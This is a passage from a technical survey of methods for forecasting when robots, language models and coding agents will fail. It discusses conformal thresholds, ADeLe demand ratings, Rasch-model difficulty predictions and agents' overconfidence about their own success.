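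The thresholds come from conformal prediction, which RoboART also uses. Here it limits the chance of a false alarm in a new successful run from the same distribution as the calibration runs. With ten calibration runs, that limit is at least 1/11 (about 9%), even if the threshold is the highest of the ten scores.

This limit is also an average over possible sets of calibration runs. Farid and colleagues point out that a developer has only one set, which may give too low a threshold. With a target of 10%, the chance that the actual false-alarm rate exceeds 20% is 11% with ten runs and about 2% with 50. PAC-Bayes bounds account for the chance of drawing a misleading dataset, but they need many more runs to give a useful result.

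FIPER's rates in the table above come from a simple threshold with no guarantee on the false-alarm rate. Two kinds of threshold with a guarantee were set for false-alarm rates between 1% and 10%, but their actual rates averaged 13% and 16%, and they detected only 59% and 72% of failures. The researchers attribute the excess false alarms to the shifted test runs, which the guarantee doesn't cover. They also suspect that using the same few runs to train the detector and set its threshold contributed.

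*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) notes that worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in operator behavior can invalidate the guarantee after deployment. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) treats its error level as approximate because it omits the usual small-sample correction. *SAFECAST* (2026) found that using deliberately perturbed runs for both training and calibration can improve detection under shift. This should help most when the perturbations resemble the shift the robot later encounters.

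Calibrating a detector on successful runs alone cannot guarantee that it will catch failures, however many runs are used. Successful runs show how high the score gets when all goes well, but a failed run could produce the same scores. Agia states that a guarantee would require calibrating on failed runs as well.

### Why an alarm is not a probability of failure

A limit on false alarms concerns the chance of an alarm given that the run will succeed. The robot's operator wants to know the chance that the run will fail given an alarm. If d is the share of failures detected, a the share of successes with a false alarm, and q the policy's failure rate, then

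chance of failure after an alarm = dq / (dq + a(1 − q))

Averaged over its five tasks, FIPER raises an alarm in 92% of failed runs (d) and 35% of successful runs (a). With the same threshold, the chance that a run with an alarm fails is 72% if half of all runs fail, 23% if 10% fail, and under 3% if 1% fail. Successful calibration runs provide information only about a, but this chance also depends on d and on the share of runs that fail (q).

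The share of runs with an alarm is dq + a(1 − q), so a developer can use it to estimate the failure rate q in a new environment only if they know d and a there. With the embedding detectors in Agia's test, a rose from 5% or less to 100% when the box size changed. Every run triggered an alarm, so the alarms gave no information about the policy's success rate, which was 41%. To measure d and a again, a developer would have to run the robot with the new boxes and record which runs succeeded, which would give the success rate directly.

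The networks that Farid and colleagues trained output a probability of failure, but an alarm depends only on whether that probability exceeds 50%. Their bound limits how often the resulting yes-or-no prediction is wrong, so it would be the same whether a network always output 51% or 49%, or always output 99% or 1%. Someone could check the calibration of these probabilities on the 20,000 simulated drone environments held out for testing, then repeat the check with obstacles arranged in a way that the predictor had not encountered in training.

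## Predicting language models' success on unseen tasks and benchmarks

Language models answer questions quickly and cheaply, so researchers can collect thousands of results for one model and still withhold entire types of questions for testing. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, which appeared as a preprint in March 2025 and in *Nature* in April 2026, reports such a test and introduces ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), a set of 16,108 questions with ratings of what each one demands. The researchers trained assessors to predict which questions a language model would answer correctly. They then measured the assessors' discrimination and calibration on familiar tasks, on tasks withheld from training, and on entire benchmarks withheld from training.

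### Rating what a question demands

The questions come from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, on subjects such as chemistry, medical calculation, law-school entrance exams and the order of events. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated every question from 0 to 5 on 18 scales, using a written rubric for each scale. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover knowledge of broad fields. The other two rate how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. A nineteenth measure is the chance that a random guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

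The researchers intended each level to be about ten times as selective as the one below, so roughly one person in 100 should be able to answer a question at level 3, and one in 1,000 at level 4. They did not test this rule of thumb by giving people the questions. On a sample they checked, GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with the consensus of human raters.

They then gave all the questions to 15 language models, including six from OpenAI, five of Meta's Llama models and four small DeepSeek models. The weakest, Babbage-002, answered 10% correctly and the strongest, OpenAI's o1, answered 84%. For each model, they trained a *random forest*, a collection of decision trees, on the 19 numbers. Each tree sorts questions into groups by a series of tests, such as whether the logical demand is above 3, and outputs the success rate of the training questions in the same group. The forest averages these rates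 to get a probability of success. Training each forest took about four seconds on a laptop processor.

### One ability profile and two mathematics questions

The same ratings also give a more readable description of a model. For each scale, the researchers plotted the model's success rate against the level of demand, using only questions on which no other demand was higher. The model's ability on that scale is roughly the level at which its success rate falls to 50%.

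DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B has an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in inductive reasoning. A typical question from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, has demands of 2, 1 and 0 on these scales. Questions from the hard part of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, have demands of around 4 and sometimes 5. The table converts the gap between ability and demand into a chance of success with a standard logistic curve, 1/(1 + e^−(ability − demand)).

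| | Ability | GSM8K question: demand and chance | OlymMATH question: demand and chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative reasoning | 4.5 | 2, 92% | 5, 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 4.3 | 1, 96% | 4, 57% |
| Inductive reasoning | 4.2 | 0, 99% | 4, 55% |

If the model needs all three abilities and they succeed or fail independently, its chance of answering correctly is the product of the three probabilities, or 88% for the first question and 12% for the second. The model answered 90.5% of GSM8K and 13.3% of the hard OlymMATH questions correctly. This match is closer than one should expect from the method, because the calculation ignores 15 other demands and assumes one particular profile for the olympiad question.

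The supplement to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* tests a similar formula on the whole set, averaging over all 19 numbers instead of multiplying three. The best version had an AUROC of 0.76 and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.11. Comparing profiles is therefore a reasonable way to guess which questions are harder for a model, but it gives poor probabilities. The random forest does better because it learns from the model's results how the demands combine.

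### Results at three distances

The researchers compared the forest with two predictors that use the text of the question. One is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned to predict success. Fine-tuning took about 300 hours on a graphics processor for each subject model. The other is a random forest whose input is the average of the question's *word embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. The averages below give more weight to subject models that answered more questions correctly.

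| Predictor | Familiar tasks: AUROC, ECE | Held-out tasks: AUROC, ECE | Held-out benchmarks: AUROC, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated demands | 0.84, 0.01 | 0.81, 0.02 | 0.75, 0.04 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.84, 0.04 | 0.79, 0.08 | 0.69, 0.12 |
| Word embeddings | 0.81, 0.03 | 0.74, 0.05 | 0.48, 0.11 |

The results for rated demands are the same in the preprint and the *Nature* version.

On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned Llama predictor had a higher AUROC than the rated demands for 10 of the 15 subject models, but on held-out benchmarks the rated demands had the higher AUROC for all 15. As with the failure detectors for the box-closing robots, a test in familiar conditions would not have shown which predictor would keep working in new ones.

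Calibration on familiar tasks is an even weaker guide to calibration on held-out benchmarks. The researchers also trained the forest on only three of the 19 numbers: how unusual the question is, how long it takes and how hard it is to guess. This version's ECE was slightly better than the full version's on familiar tasks (0.006 versus 0.011) but more than twice as high on held-out benchmarks (0.089 versus 0.037).

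The two random forests give the cleanest comparison because they use the same learning method and differ mainly in their inputs. Word embeddings capture what a question is about, which on familiar tasks is often enough to identify its benchmark. A predictor can score well from that alone, since GPT-4o correctly answered 99% of the questions in a benchmark on date arithmetic but only 27% of those in ChemLLMBench. This knowledge is useless for a benchmark the predictor has never seen, whereas a rating of 4 for logical reasoning should mean much the same in any benchmark.

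### How a score can be worse than guessing

The word embeddings had an AUROC of 0.48 on held-out benchmarks, which suggests that they were slightly misleading. The AUROC was lower for the strongest subject models, at about 0.40 for GPT-4o and o1, but it was 0.69 for Babbage-002. The way the test works may partly explain this.

Suppose there are ten benchmarks of equal size, and a model succeeds on 90% of the questions in five of them and 50% in the other five. A predictor is trained on nine benchmarks and tested on the tenth. If it has learned nothing about the questions, it forecasts the average success rate of the nine. Holding out an easy benchmark lowers this average to 68%, and holding out a hard one raises it to 72%, so the easy questions get the lower forecasts. The AUROC is 0.5 within each benchmark but 0.26 when all the forecasts are pooled.

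A predictor that predicts the average for unfamiliar text would show some of this effect, so the embeddings may be uninformative rather than misleading on new benchmarks. The effect could also lower the AUROC of the other two predictors, but by less, because their forecasts depend more on the question. How the researchers combined the benchmarks affects the exact values but probably not the ranking of the three predictors.

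### One calibration error for twenty benchmarks

In the methods section of the *Nature* version, the researchers specify ten equal bins for the ECE, but not whether they calculated it separately for each held-out benchmark or for all of them together. Two results suggest that they pooled the questions. In the calibration plots for familiar tasks, the bin counts add up to all 16,108 questions. The ECE for o1 on held-out benchmarks is also only 0.015. A benchmark has about 800 questions on average, and with that many, even a perfectly calibrated predictor with forecasts spread like those for o1 would have an ECE of about 0.025 by chance. An average over separate benchmarks could hardly be lower.

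When expected calibration error is pooled across benchmarks, errors in opposite directions can cancel, as they can between environments. GPT-4o answered 88.0% of questions correctly in MedCalcBench, a medical benchmark, and 72.8% in MenatQA, which is about events in time. A forecast of 80% for both would be about 8 points too low for MedCalcBench and 7 points too high for MenatQA, but these errors would almost cancel if the benchmarks were the same size.

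Forecasts for o1 had a lower ECE on held-out benchmarks (0.015) than on held-out tasks (0.033), but their AUROC was also lower (0.71 compared with 0.81). Less informative forecasts have no obvious reason to be better calibrated, so cancelling errors are a plausible cause of the lower ECE.

Someone who wants to use a model for a new kind of work needs to know how accurate the forecast is on a single new benchmark, rather than on average across 20. The most useful figure would be the gap between the average forecast and the actual success rate on each held-out benchmark. With 800 questions, the actual rate is known to within about 3 points, so a gap of 8 points would be clear. *ADeLe v1.0*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, describes a platform where the questions and the models' individual results are public, so outsiders could calculate these gaps.

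The 20 benchmarks are also not 20 independent kinds of shift. The researchers took them from nine papers, and three of the benchmarks (MenatQA, TempReason and TimeQA) are meant to measure reasoning about events in time. If only one of the three is held out, the predictor has still trained on two similar benchmarks. Holding out all the benchmarks from one paper at a time would be a harder test.

### Is the range of demands to blame?

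The researchers give two explanations for the lower AUROC on held-out benchmarks. First, the 63 tasks do not cover all combinations of demands. Questions in ChemLLMBench, for example, have demands that hardly overlap with those of other benchmarks, so a forest that has not trained on them has to extrapolate. Second, too few questions are hard enough to make the strongest models fail. They expect that training questions with better coverage could raise the AUROC on new benchmarks to the level reached on familiar ones.

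Many of the questions have nearly the same ratings. The researchers could remove 62% of the set by thinning out these questions and still get similar ability profiles for all 15 models. This clustering makes gaps elsewhere more likely, but it doesn't show that the gaps caused the decline.

The results for individual models count against the second explanation. From familiar tasks to held-out benchmarks, the AUROC of predictions from the rated demands fell by 0.08 to 0.14 for the six reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, and by 0.03 to 0.09 for the other nine. One of the largest declines, from 0.81 to 0.68, was for a DeepSeek model that answered only 56% of the questions correctly, which gave the predictor plenty of failures to learn from. GPT-4o answered 71% correctly, and its AUROC fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. A shortage of hard questions cannot explain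 why the weaker model was less predictable. How reasoning models succeed may differ between benchmarks in ways that the ratings don't capture.

One way to separate these possibilities would be to match each question in a held-out benchmark with training questions that have nearly the same 19 ratings, then compare the model's success rates on the two groups. If gaps in coverage are the whole problem, the rates should agree wherever there are good matches, and the forecasts there should be as accurate as on familiar tasks. If the rates differ, the ratings omit something that matters, and more questions of the same kind would not solve the problem.

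The other test would be to keep all 20 benchmarks in the training data but create a gap by removing every question with a logical demand of, say, 4 or more, then evaluate the forest on the removed questions. If its AUROC fell as far as it does on new benchmarks, that would support the researchers' explanation.

### Cleaner questions and older models

Two features of the study may make a model's success look more predictable than it would be in use. First, the researchers removed 27% of their initial 21,996 questions, mostly because the official answer seemed wrong, the wording was ambiguous, or two language models did not clearly agree on whether GPT-4o's answer was right. Removing these questions makes sense for studying abilities, but people often ask ambiguous questions. Second, GPT-4o rated the demands of questions that it then had to answer, and it was the most predictable of the 15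 models. This seems to be a minor problem, since ratings by DeepSeek-V3 gave similarly good predictions.

The age of the subject models matters more. All 15 date from early 2025 or before, and the benchmarks are from 2024. Even at the highest level of demand, the best of them had a success rate well above zero. The random forest would have few failures to learn from if a model answered nearly all the questions correctly. The preprint of *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* proposes a second set of rubrics for levels 5 to 10 and harder questions, such as less adversarial versions of those in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge.

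Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for a wider audience, mentions that GPT-5 is better at reasoning than standard models, but gives no AUROC or calibration error for predictions of its performance. It also says the predictions are about 88% accurate for GPT-4o and the largest Llama model on new tasks. This may loosely describe the AUROCs on familiar tasks, which were 0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for the Llama model. On held-out benchmarks, they were 0.83 and 0.82. An AUROC of 0.88 doesn't mean that 88% of the forecasts are right, and always forecasting success would be right for 71% of GPT-4o's answers.

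### How many questions can a user accept?

A user may care less about the assessor's score than about how much work they can safely give to the model. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) scores a language model and its assessor together. The user accepts only questions for which the assessor's predicted chance of success is above a threshold. The score is the largest share of questions the user can accept while keeping the model's error rate on them below 5%, 10% or 20%.

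Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. Its assessor forecasts a 0.95 chance of success on 400 questions, and the model gets 388 of them right. The forecast is 0.8 for another 200, of which 160 are right, and 0.4 for the remaining 400, of which 152 are right. With a 5% limit on errors, the user can accept only the first group, where 3% of the answers are wrong. With a 10% limit, they can also accept the second group, since 8.7% of the 600 answers are wrong. Adding the third group would raise the error rate to 30%. The model and assessor together therefore score 40% at the 5% limit, and 60% at both the 10% and 20% limits.

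A second model might answer 94% of the questions correctly but have an assessor that gives every question the same forecast. This pair would score 0% at the 5% limit and 100% at the other two. Which pair is better depends on how many errors the user can tolerate. Scoring the assessor alone would give a perfect result to a model that always fails, because its failures are easy to predict.

PredictaBoard has results for 41 models on the 11,383 questions of MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. It also has results for 38 of them on the 5,761 questions of BIG-Bench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks. Assessors, which predict whether a model will answer a question correctly, train on part of MMLU-Pro, and BIG-Bench-Hard tests how well they predict success on different tasks. Assessors may use a model's internal activations while it processes the question, but not its answer, so a persuasive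 wrong answer cannot affect their predictions.

Like the AUROC, the score depends only on the order of the forecasts, not on their calibration. If the assessor in the example gave forecasts of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 instead, the score would be the same. But a user who trusted those forecasts and accepted every answer with a forecast above 0.95 would accept all 1,000 answers, and 30% of them would be wrong.

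The published score uses the test results to find the best threshold, but in practice a user has to choose the threshold before seeing any results from the new benchmark. A stricter test would set the threshold on MMLU-Pro, apply it to BIG-Bench-Hard, and report the share of questions accepted and the actual error rate. That would show whether a user who wanted an error rate of at most 5% would have got it.

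### What error should an assessor learn to predict?

Developers also have to decide what a predictor should minimize during training. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found that the measure users care about is not always the best choice. They tested assessors on 20 prediction problems with tabular data. In their leading example, a model estimates households' energy use, and an assessor predicts the squared error of each estimate. Developers can train the assessor to predict squared error directly, or train it to predict a different measure of the error and convert its output to a squared error afterwards.

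One measure that worked well was the *logistic error*. For an error e, it is the size of

2 / (1 + e^(−Be)) − 1

where the e being raised to a power is the mathematical constant 2.718, and B is set so that an error of average size counts as 0.5. An error ten times the average counts as almost exactly 1, twice as much as an average one. With squared errors it would count 100 times as much. Very large errors are often due to chance, so an assessor that learns from squared errors may spend much of its effort on cases that nobody could predict.

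Training an assessor on signed errors, which also record whether each estimate was too high or too low, was not generally better than training it on the size of the errors alone. For subject models that output class probabilities, training the assessor on the logarithmic score helped it predict the quadratic score, which is closely related to the Brier score.

Converting a forecast from one error measure to another can make it miscalibrated. Suppose an estimate of a household's energy use is equally likely to be off by 1 unit or by 3. The average error is 2, which gives 4 when squared, but the average squared error is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. Squaring the forecast of an assessor that predicts the average error perfectly would therefore underestimate the average squared error. Developers who need calibrated values should check the converted forecasts against actual results.

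These experiments do not settle which loss to use for assessors of language models. ADeLe marks each answer right or wrong, so it has none of the extreme errors that the logistic error dampens. For such outcomes, the Brier and logarithmic scores are both best in expectation when the predicted probabilities match the true ones, but it is unclear which leads to better forecasts on new benchmarks. ADeLe's random forests in effect minimize a squared error, whereas developers usually fine-tune models like the Llama predictor on the logarithmic score. The comparison between them therefore probably varied the training loss as well as the inputs. Training several assessors on the same ratings with different losses, then testing them on held-out benchmarks, would separate the effect of the loss from that of the inputs.

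### Single answers and long tasks

The language model results above all concern tasks in which the model reads a question and writes a single response. An agent that repairs software or books a trip takes many actions, and each one changes what it faces next. Someone rating the demands of a question can read all of it beforehand, but can't foresee every error message or web page that an agent will meet.

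Small errors in forecasting single steps also grow with the length of a task. If an agent must succeed at 20 steps in a row and a predictor gives each an independent 95% chance, the forecast is that the agent will complete the task 36% of the time. If the true chance per step is 93%, the agent will complete it only 23% of the time. Agents can also notice and correct their mistakes, which would make the forecast too low instead.

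## Predicting which coding tasks an agent will solve

A coding agent here is a language model together with a *scaffold*, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. Public leaderboards record which agent solved which task. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, used these records to predict whether an agent will solve a multi-step software task that no agent has attempted. Such forecasts could save money, since running one agent through SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from Python projects, costs $350 to $500.

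### Ability minus difficulty

The method builds on *item response theory*, which psychologists developed to analyse exams. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty β. The chance of a correct answer is

P(success) = σ(θ − β), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

ADeLe's ability profiles use a similar curve, but its demand levels come from written rubrics. The Rasch model estimates both ability and difficulty from the results. A fitting program takes a table of agents and tasks, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and looks for abilities and difficulties that make those results likely. A task that only the strongest agents solve gets a high difficulty. Only the difference between θ and β matters, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would not change the forecasts. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski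 and Meyer, 2026) fixes the scale by setting the average ability to zero.

Ge and colleagues fitted one such scale to four coding benchmarks. The model GPT-5.1-Codex has an ability of 1.894 on this scale, and a scaffold called Terminus 2 contributes −0.490. The average task in SWE-bench Pro, a harder counterpart to SWE-bench Verified, has a difficulty of 0.407. The difference between the combined ability and the difficulty is 1.894 − 0.490 − 0.407, or about 1, which gives a 73% chance of success. Predicting the difficulty 1 point too high would lower the difference to about 0 and the forecast to 50%. The same error would change the forecast less for an easy task, for example from 95% to 88%.

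An error of 1 is large compared with the differences between current agents. *CWE-bench* (2026) fits the Rasch model to 250 security tasks. The fitted model predicts that the top group of agents, which includes Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, has a 77% chance of solving the task of median difficulty, compared with 61% for a middle group and 42% for the rest, so neighbouring groups differ in ability by only about 0.8.

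### Difficulty from the task's files

The ordinary Rasch model cannot estimate the difficulty of a task that no agent has tried. Ge and colleagues predict it from the issue text, the repository (the project's existing code), the tests that will check the agent's work, and a reference solution. They turn these into numerical features in two ways. In the first, Claude Opus 4.6 rates the task on 12 scales, such as how much debugging it needs, and GPT-5.4 explores the repository and rates the task on three more. In the second, a smaller language model produces an embedding of the issue and the solution. A ridge regression, which is a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, then learns to predict the fitted difficulties from these features.

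Predictors that used only the issue text had an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.79 on new tasks, depending on the benchmark, and those that used all four sources had 0.75 to 0.85. Removing only the solution lowered the AUROC by at most 0.012 on three of the benchmarks. On the fourth, GSO, it fell from 0.774 to 0.728, barely above the 0.718 from using each agent's average success rate. GSO tasks require agents to speed up a program to at least 95% of the speed an expert achieved, so it makes sense that the expert's solution helps a lot in predicting difficulty.

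A developer deciding whether to give an agent a new bug doesn't have the reference solution that benchmark designers usually have. Only the results without the solution are relevant to that developer, and even those rely on tests that may not exist yet.

### One number for the model and one for the scaffold

The second extension splits an agent's ability into a sum:

P(success) = σ(θ_model + θ_scaffold − β)

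Different leaderboards rarely include the same agents, but they often share models or scaffolds. Splitting an agent's ability into a model part and a scaffold part therefore makes it possible to put several benchmarks on one scale. *Messier* (2026), a collection of agent results, warns that abilities are comparable only between models that have enough benchmarks in common. The split can also forecast how a known model will perform with a known scaffold it hasn't been paired with before, but not how a new language model will perform, because the method estimates a model's ability from its past results and can't infer it from a description.

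The evidence that an agent's ability is the sum of a model part and a scaffold part is limited. On withheld results, predictions from the sum had an AUROC at most 0.005 lower than predictions from a separate ability for each agent. But when Ge and colleagues replaced the sum with the larger of the two numbers, the AUROC on SWE-bench Verified fell only from 0.939 to 0.937, so AUROC hardly distinguishes between very different rules. Also, 46 of the 72 scaffolds appear only once in the data, which makes it hard to separate their contribution from their model's.

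Other studies found that some scaffolds work better with some models than with others. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that, in a test with only 15 tasks, one scaffold was among the best for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the second worst for Claude Haiku 4.5. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed 22 benchmarks and estimated how reliably they rank agents, where 1 is perfect. Reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for fixed pairs of model and scaffold, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for the models themselves. A scaffold that helped every model equally would not lower the reliability for models, so the low values suggest interactions between model and scaffold that adding their separate effects would miss. The size of these interactions is uncertain because most benchmarks in the main dataset had only two or three scaffolds.

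### Four kinds of withheld results

Ge and colleagues tested their forecasts on four kinds of withheld data. The upper bound in the table comes from a Rasch model fitted to all the results, including the withheld ones.

| Withheld | AUROC | Simple baseline | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single results of known agents on known tasks | 0.81–0.94 | none | 0.92–0.95 |
| New pairings of known models and scaffolds | 0.92–0.93 | 0.84–0.85 | 0.94–0.95 |
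| New tasks in a known benchmark | 0.76–0.84 | 0.66–0.73 | 0.92–0.95 |
| All of SWE-bench Pro | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| All of GSO | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.91 |

The figures for whole benchmarks come from the judges' ratings alone, which worked best there. Adding the embeddings lowered the figures to 0.67 and 0.72, although the combination worked best for new tasks on three of the four known benchmarks.

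AUROC also depends on how well a predictor separates strong agents from weak ones. The baseline for new tasks uses only each agent's average success rate, yet it reaches 0.66 to 0.73 because many of the compared pairs are a success by a strong agent and a failure by a weak one. On a set of 17 benchmarks, Krsteski and Meyer gave every task the same difficulty and still got an AUROC of 0.715. Giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark raised this to 0.806.

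They therefore prefer to check whether a predictor ranks tasks within a benchmark correctly by difficulty. Their own predictor, which uses different features from Ge and colleagues', had a rank correlation with the fitted difficulties of 0.40 on known benchmarks and 0.23 on unseen ones. Someone with a single agent could instead calculate the AUROC for that agent, on which the baseline would score 0.5.

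Some of a task's difficulty may be impossible to predict from its description. Krsteski and Meyer's predictor rated one SWE-bench Verified task as about average in difficulty, but agents solved it in only 9% of attempts. An OpenAI audit had found that the task's description left out necessary information.

### How forecasts for a whole benchmark can be too high

Ge and colleagues report no Brier score, expected calibration error or calibration curve in the main text or appendices. AUROC does not measure calibration, so their forecasts for a whole benchmark could be far too high.

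Suppose the regression, trained on three benchmarks, predicts that every GSO task is 1 point easier than it is. The average GSO task has a difficulty of 2.907, which gives GPT-5.1-Codex with Terminus 2 an 18% chance of solving it, but the forecast would be 38%. Every other forecast would also rise, for every agent, but their order would stay the same, so the AUROC would still be 0.74.

An error of this kind is plausible because GSO is much harder than the other benchmarks, and the features may not capture why. Ge and colleagues also adapted the wording of several rating scales to each benchmark, so a 4 for debugging complexity in GSO may not mean the same as a 4 in SWE-bench Pro. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, found a similar pattern with 33 scaffolds on eight benchmarks. When the scaffold changed, predictions of agents' scores got worse, but predictions of their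 ranking remained stable.

The forecasts may also be too extreme, even if the predicted difficulties are right on average, because the formula treats each predicted difficulty as exact. Suppose ability exceeds predicted difficulty by 2, for a forecast of 88%. If the true difference is 4 for half of such tasks and 0 for the other half, the agent will solve 98% of the first half and 50% of the second, or 74% overall. Low forecasts will be too low for the same reason.

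The AUROC for new pairings was about 0.93, and the paper's results for 30 withheld agents on SWE-bench Verified give an idea of the errors. The predicted ability of these agents differed from the ability fitted to their full results by 0.79 on average. An error of that size turns a forecast that should be 73% into 55% or 86%, and it shifts all the forecasts for an agent in the same direction. Testing the agent on about ten randomly chosen tasks gave an equally accurate estimate of its ability.

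A calibration test could use the existing data. For each withheld benchmark, one would fit

P(success) = σ(a + c(θ − predicted β))

to the actual results. Calibrated forecasts would give a close to 0 and c close to 1. A negative a would mean that forecasts near 50% are too high, and a c below 1 that the forecasts are too extreme. One would also compare the average forecast with the success rate for each agent and report a Brier score. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) defines such a score for the Rasch model's forecasts on withheld questions. It takes the questions' difficulties from other models' results, however, so it doesn't test difficulties predicted from a description.

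Two withheld benchmarks provide only two values of a, too few to estimate how large the error might be on the next benchmark. The 17 benchmarks that Krsteski and Meyer collected would give a better estimate. Their predictor would have to be changed first, because they rescaled the difficulties so that every benchmark has the same average, which removed the differences between benchmarks that are needed to forecast the success rate.

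### Predictors with published Brier scores

In *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, Al-Haque and Johnson (2026) do report calibration. They used 45,769 tasks that one agent had attempted about five times each. They predicted whether at least one attempt would succeed, using measurements such as the number of lines the reference solution deletes and the number of files in the repository. On withheld tasks, the best predictors had an AUROC of 0.863 and a Brier score of about 0.13. Always forecasting the base rate of 67.5% would score 0.219, so their Brier skill score was about 0.41. The calibration curve of one of these predictors stayed close to the ideal line.

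This is good evidence that forecasts for new tasks can be calibrated when the predictor was trained on the same agent and similar tasks. The researchers split the tasks at random, so most of the test tasks probably came from repositories that also appeared in training. A predictor using only features of the repository had a Brier score of 0.137, perhaps partly because those features identified the repository and so linked each test task to the agent's success rate there in training. A predictor using only features of the issue text scored 0.214, hardly better than predicting the base rate for every task.

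*What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) tested a predictor with only seven features on repositories withheld from training. Its expected calibration error was only 0.015, but its AUROC was 0.481, no better than guessing. The agents succeeded 94% of the time, and always forecasting that rate would have given a slightly better Brier score (0.056 instead of 0.058). This predictor was much simpler than Al-Haque and Johnson's, so its failure doesn't mean theirs would also fail on new repositories.

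If an agent can first try a task once or twice, those results strongly predict whether it will solve the task on another attempt. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) covers 17 models with about three attempts per task. Forecasting each attempt from the same model's other attempts at that task gave a Brier score of 0.103, while predicting the base rate would score about 0.24. Using only the record of the current attempt scored 0.211, and adding that record to the other attempts' results did not improve on 0.103.

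*Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) tests an EarlyEval-type predictor, which stops a run once the outcome seems clear, on agents it has not seen. Cao withheld each of ten agents in turn on SWE-bench Verified and found large errors for two of them that persisted after a correction for differences in base rates. The predictor's confidence was still about 14 points too high when it forecast success for GPT-5 mini, and 11 points too high when it forecast failure for Claude Opus 4.6. Neither error would have been visible in the average over all ten agents, so a developer who adopts a new model should check the predictor on some complete runs of that model before letting it stop any.

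## Language-model agents that predict their own failure

The predictors of coding success are separate from the agent and learn from past results. A language-model agent can also make the forecast itself if someone asks it, before or during a task, how likely it is to finish. This adds only a few words of output and requires no record of earlier attempts.

### Forecasts before a coding task

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. One copy of each model attempted each task. Another copy read the task and the project's code, without running or changing anything, and estimated the chance that the first copy would succeed. The last column below shows the Brier score from always forecasting the model's actual success rate.

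| Model | Actual success rate | Average forecast | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score of a constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.20 |

All three models were overconfident by at least 35 percentage points and had worse Brier scores than the constant forecast. Each model succeeded only 22 to 35 times, so the AUROCs are too uncertain to rule out guessing. Lowering every forecast would correct the average, but the corrected forecasts might be little more informative than the base rate. Much stronger models have appeared since this test.

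Reviewing the finished code change did not clearly improve the forecasts. Copies of the agent that reviewed it predicted success rates of 61% to 77%, and their AUROCs were slightly lower, at 0.51 to 0.58. Telling the reviewers to look for bugs reduced their overconfidence to between 20 and 40 percentage points. But for GPT-5.2-Codex, this lowered the forecasts for successes and failures by about the same amount, so an ordinary statistical correction would have worked at least as well.

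Such overconfidence can lead an agent to take on work it should refuse. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models a series of nine programming contracts that each paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. They chose the tasks so that each model could solve about half. The models decided roughly rationally given their forecasts, but they overestimated their chances of success. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many contracts and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half, and its profits rose, although it hardly improved at telling which tasks it could solve.

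### Are more capable models better calibrated?

Barkan and colleagues also asked models from three families to forecast their success on 1,140 short Python tasks. Every model was overconfident. The more capable Claude models were less overconfident and had higher AUROCs, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend. On SWE-bench Verified, where the researchers asked for a new forecast after every action, reasoning models forecast no better than the others. GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten models tested there, was the only one whose overconfidence fell substantially during a task.

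A later comparison seems more favourable to capable models. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested a large model, GLM-5.2, and two 9-billion-parameter models on tasks that an agent carries out by typing terminal commands. Each average forecast below is the model's success rate plus its reported overconfidence.

| Model | Easier tasks: actual, forecast | Harder tasks: actual, forecast |
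|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73%, 86% | 62%, 77% |
| Tmax-9B | 55%, 77% | 32%, 56% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42%, 80% | 22%, 63% |

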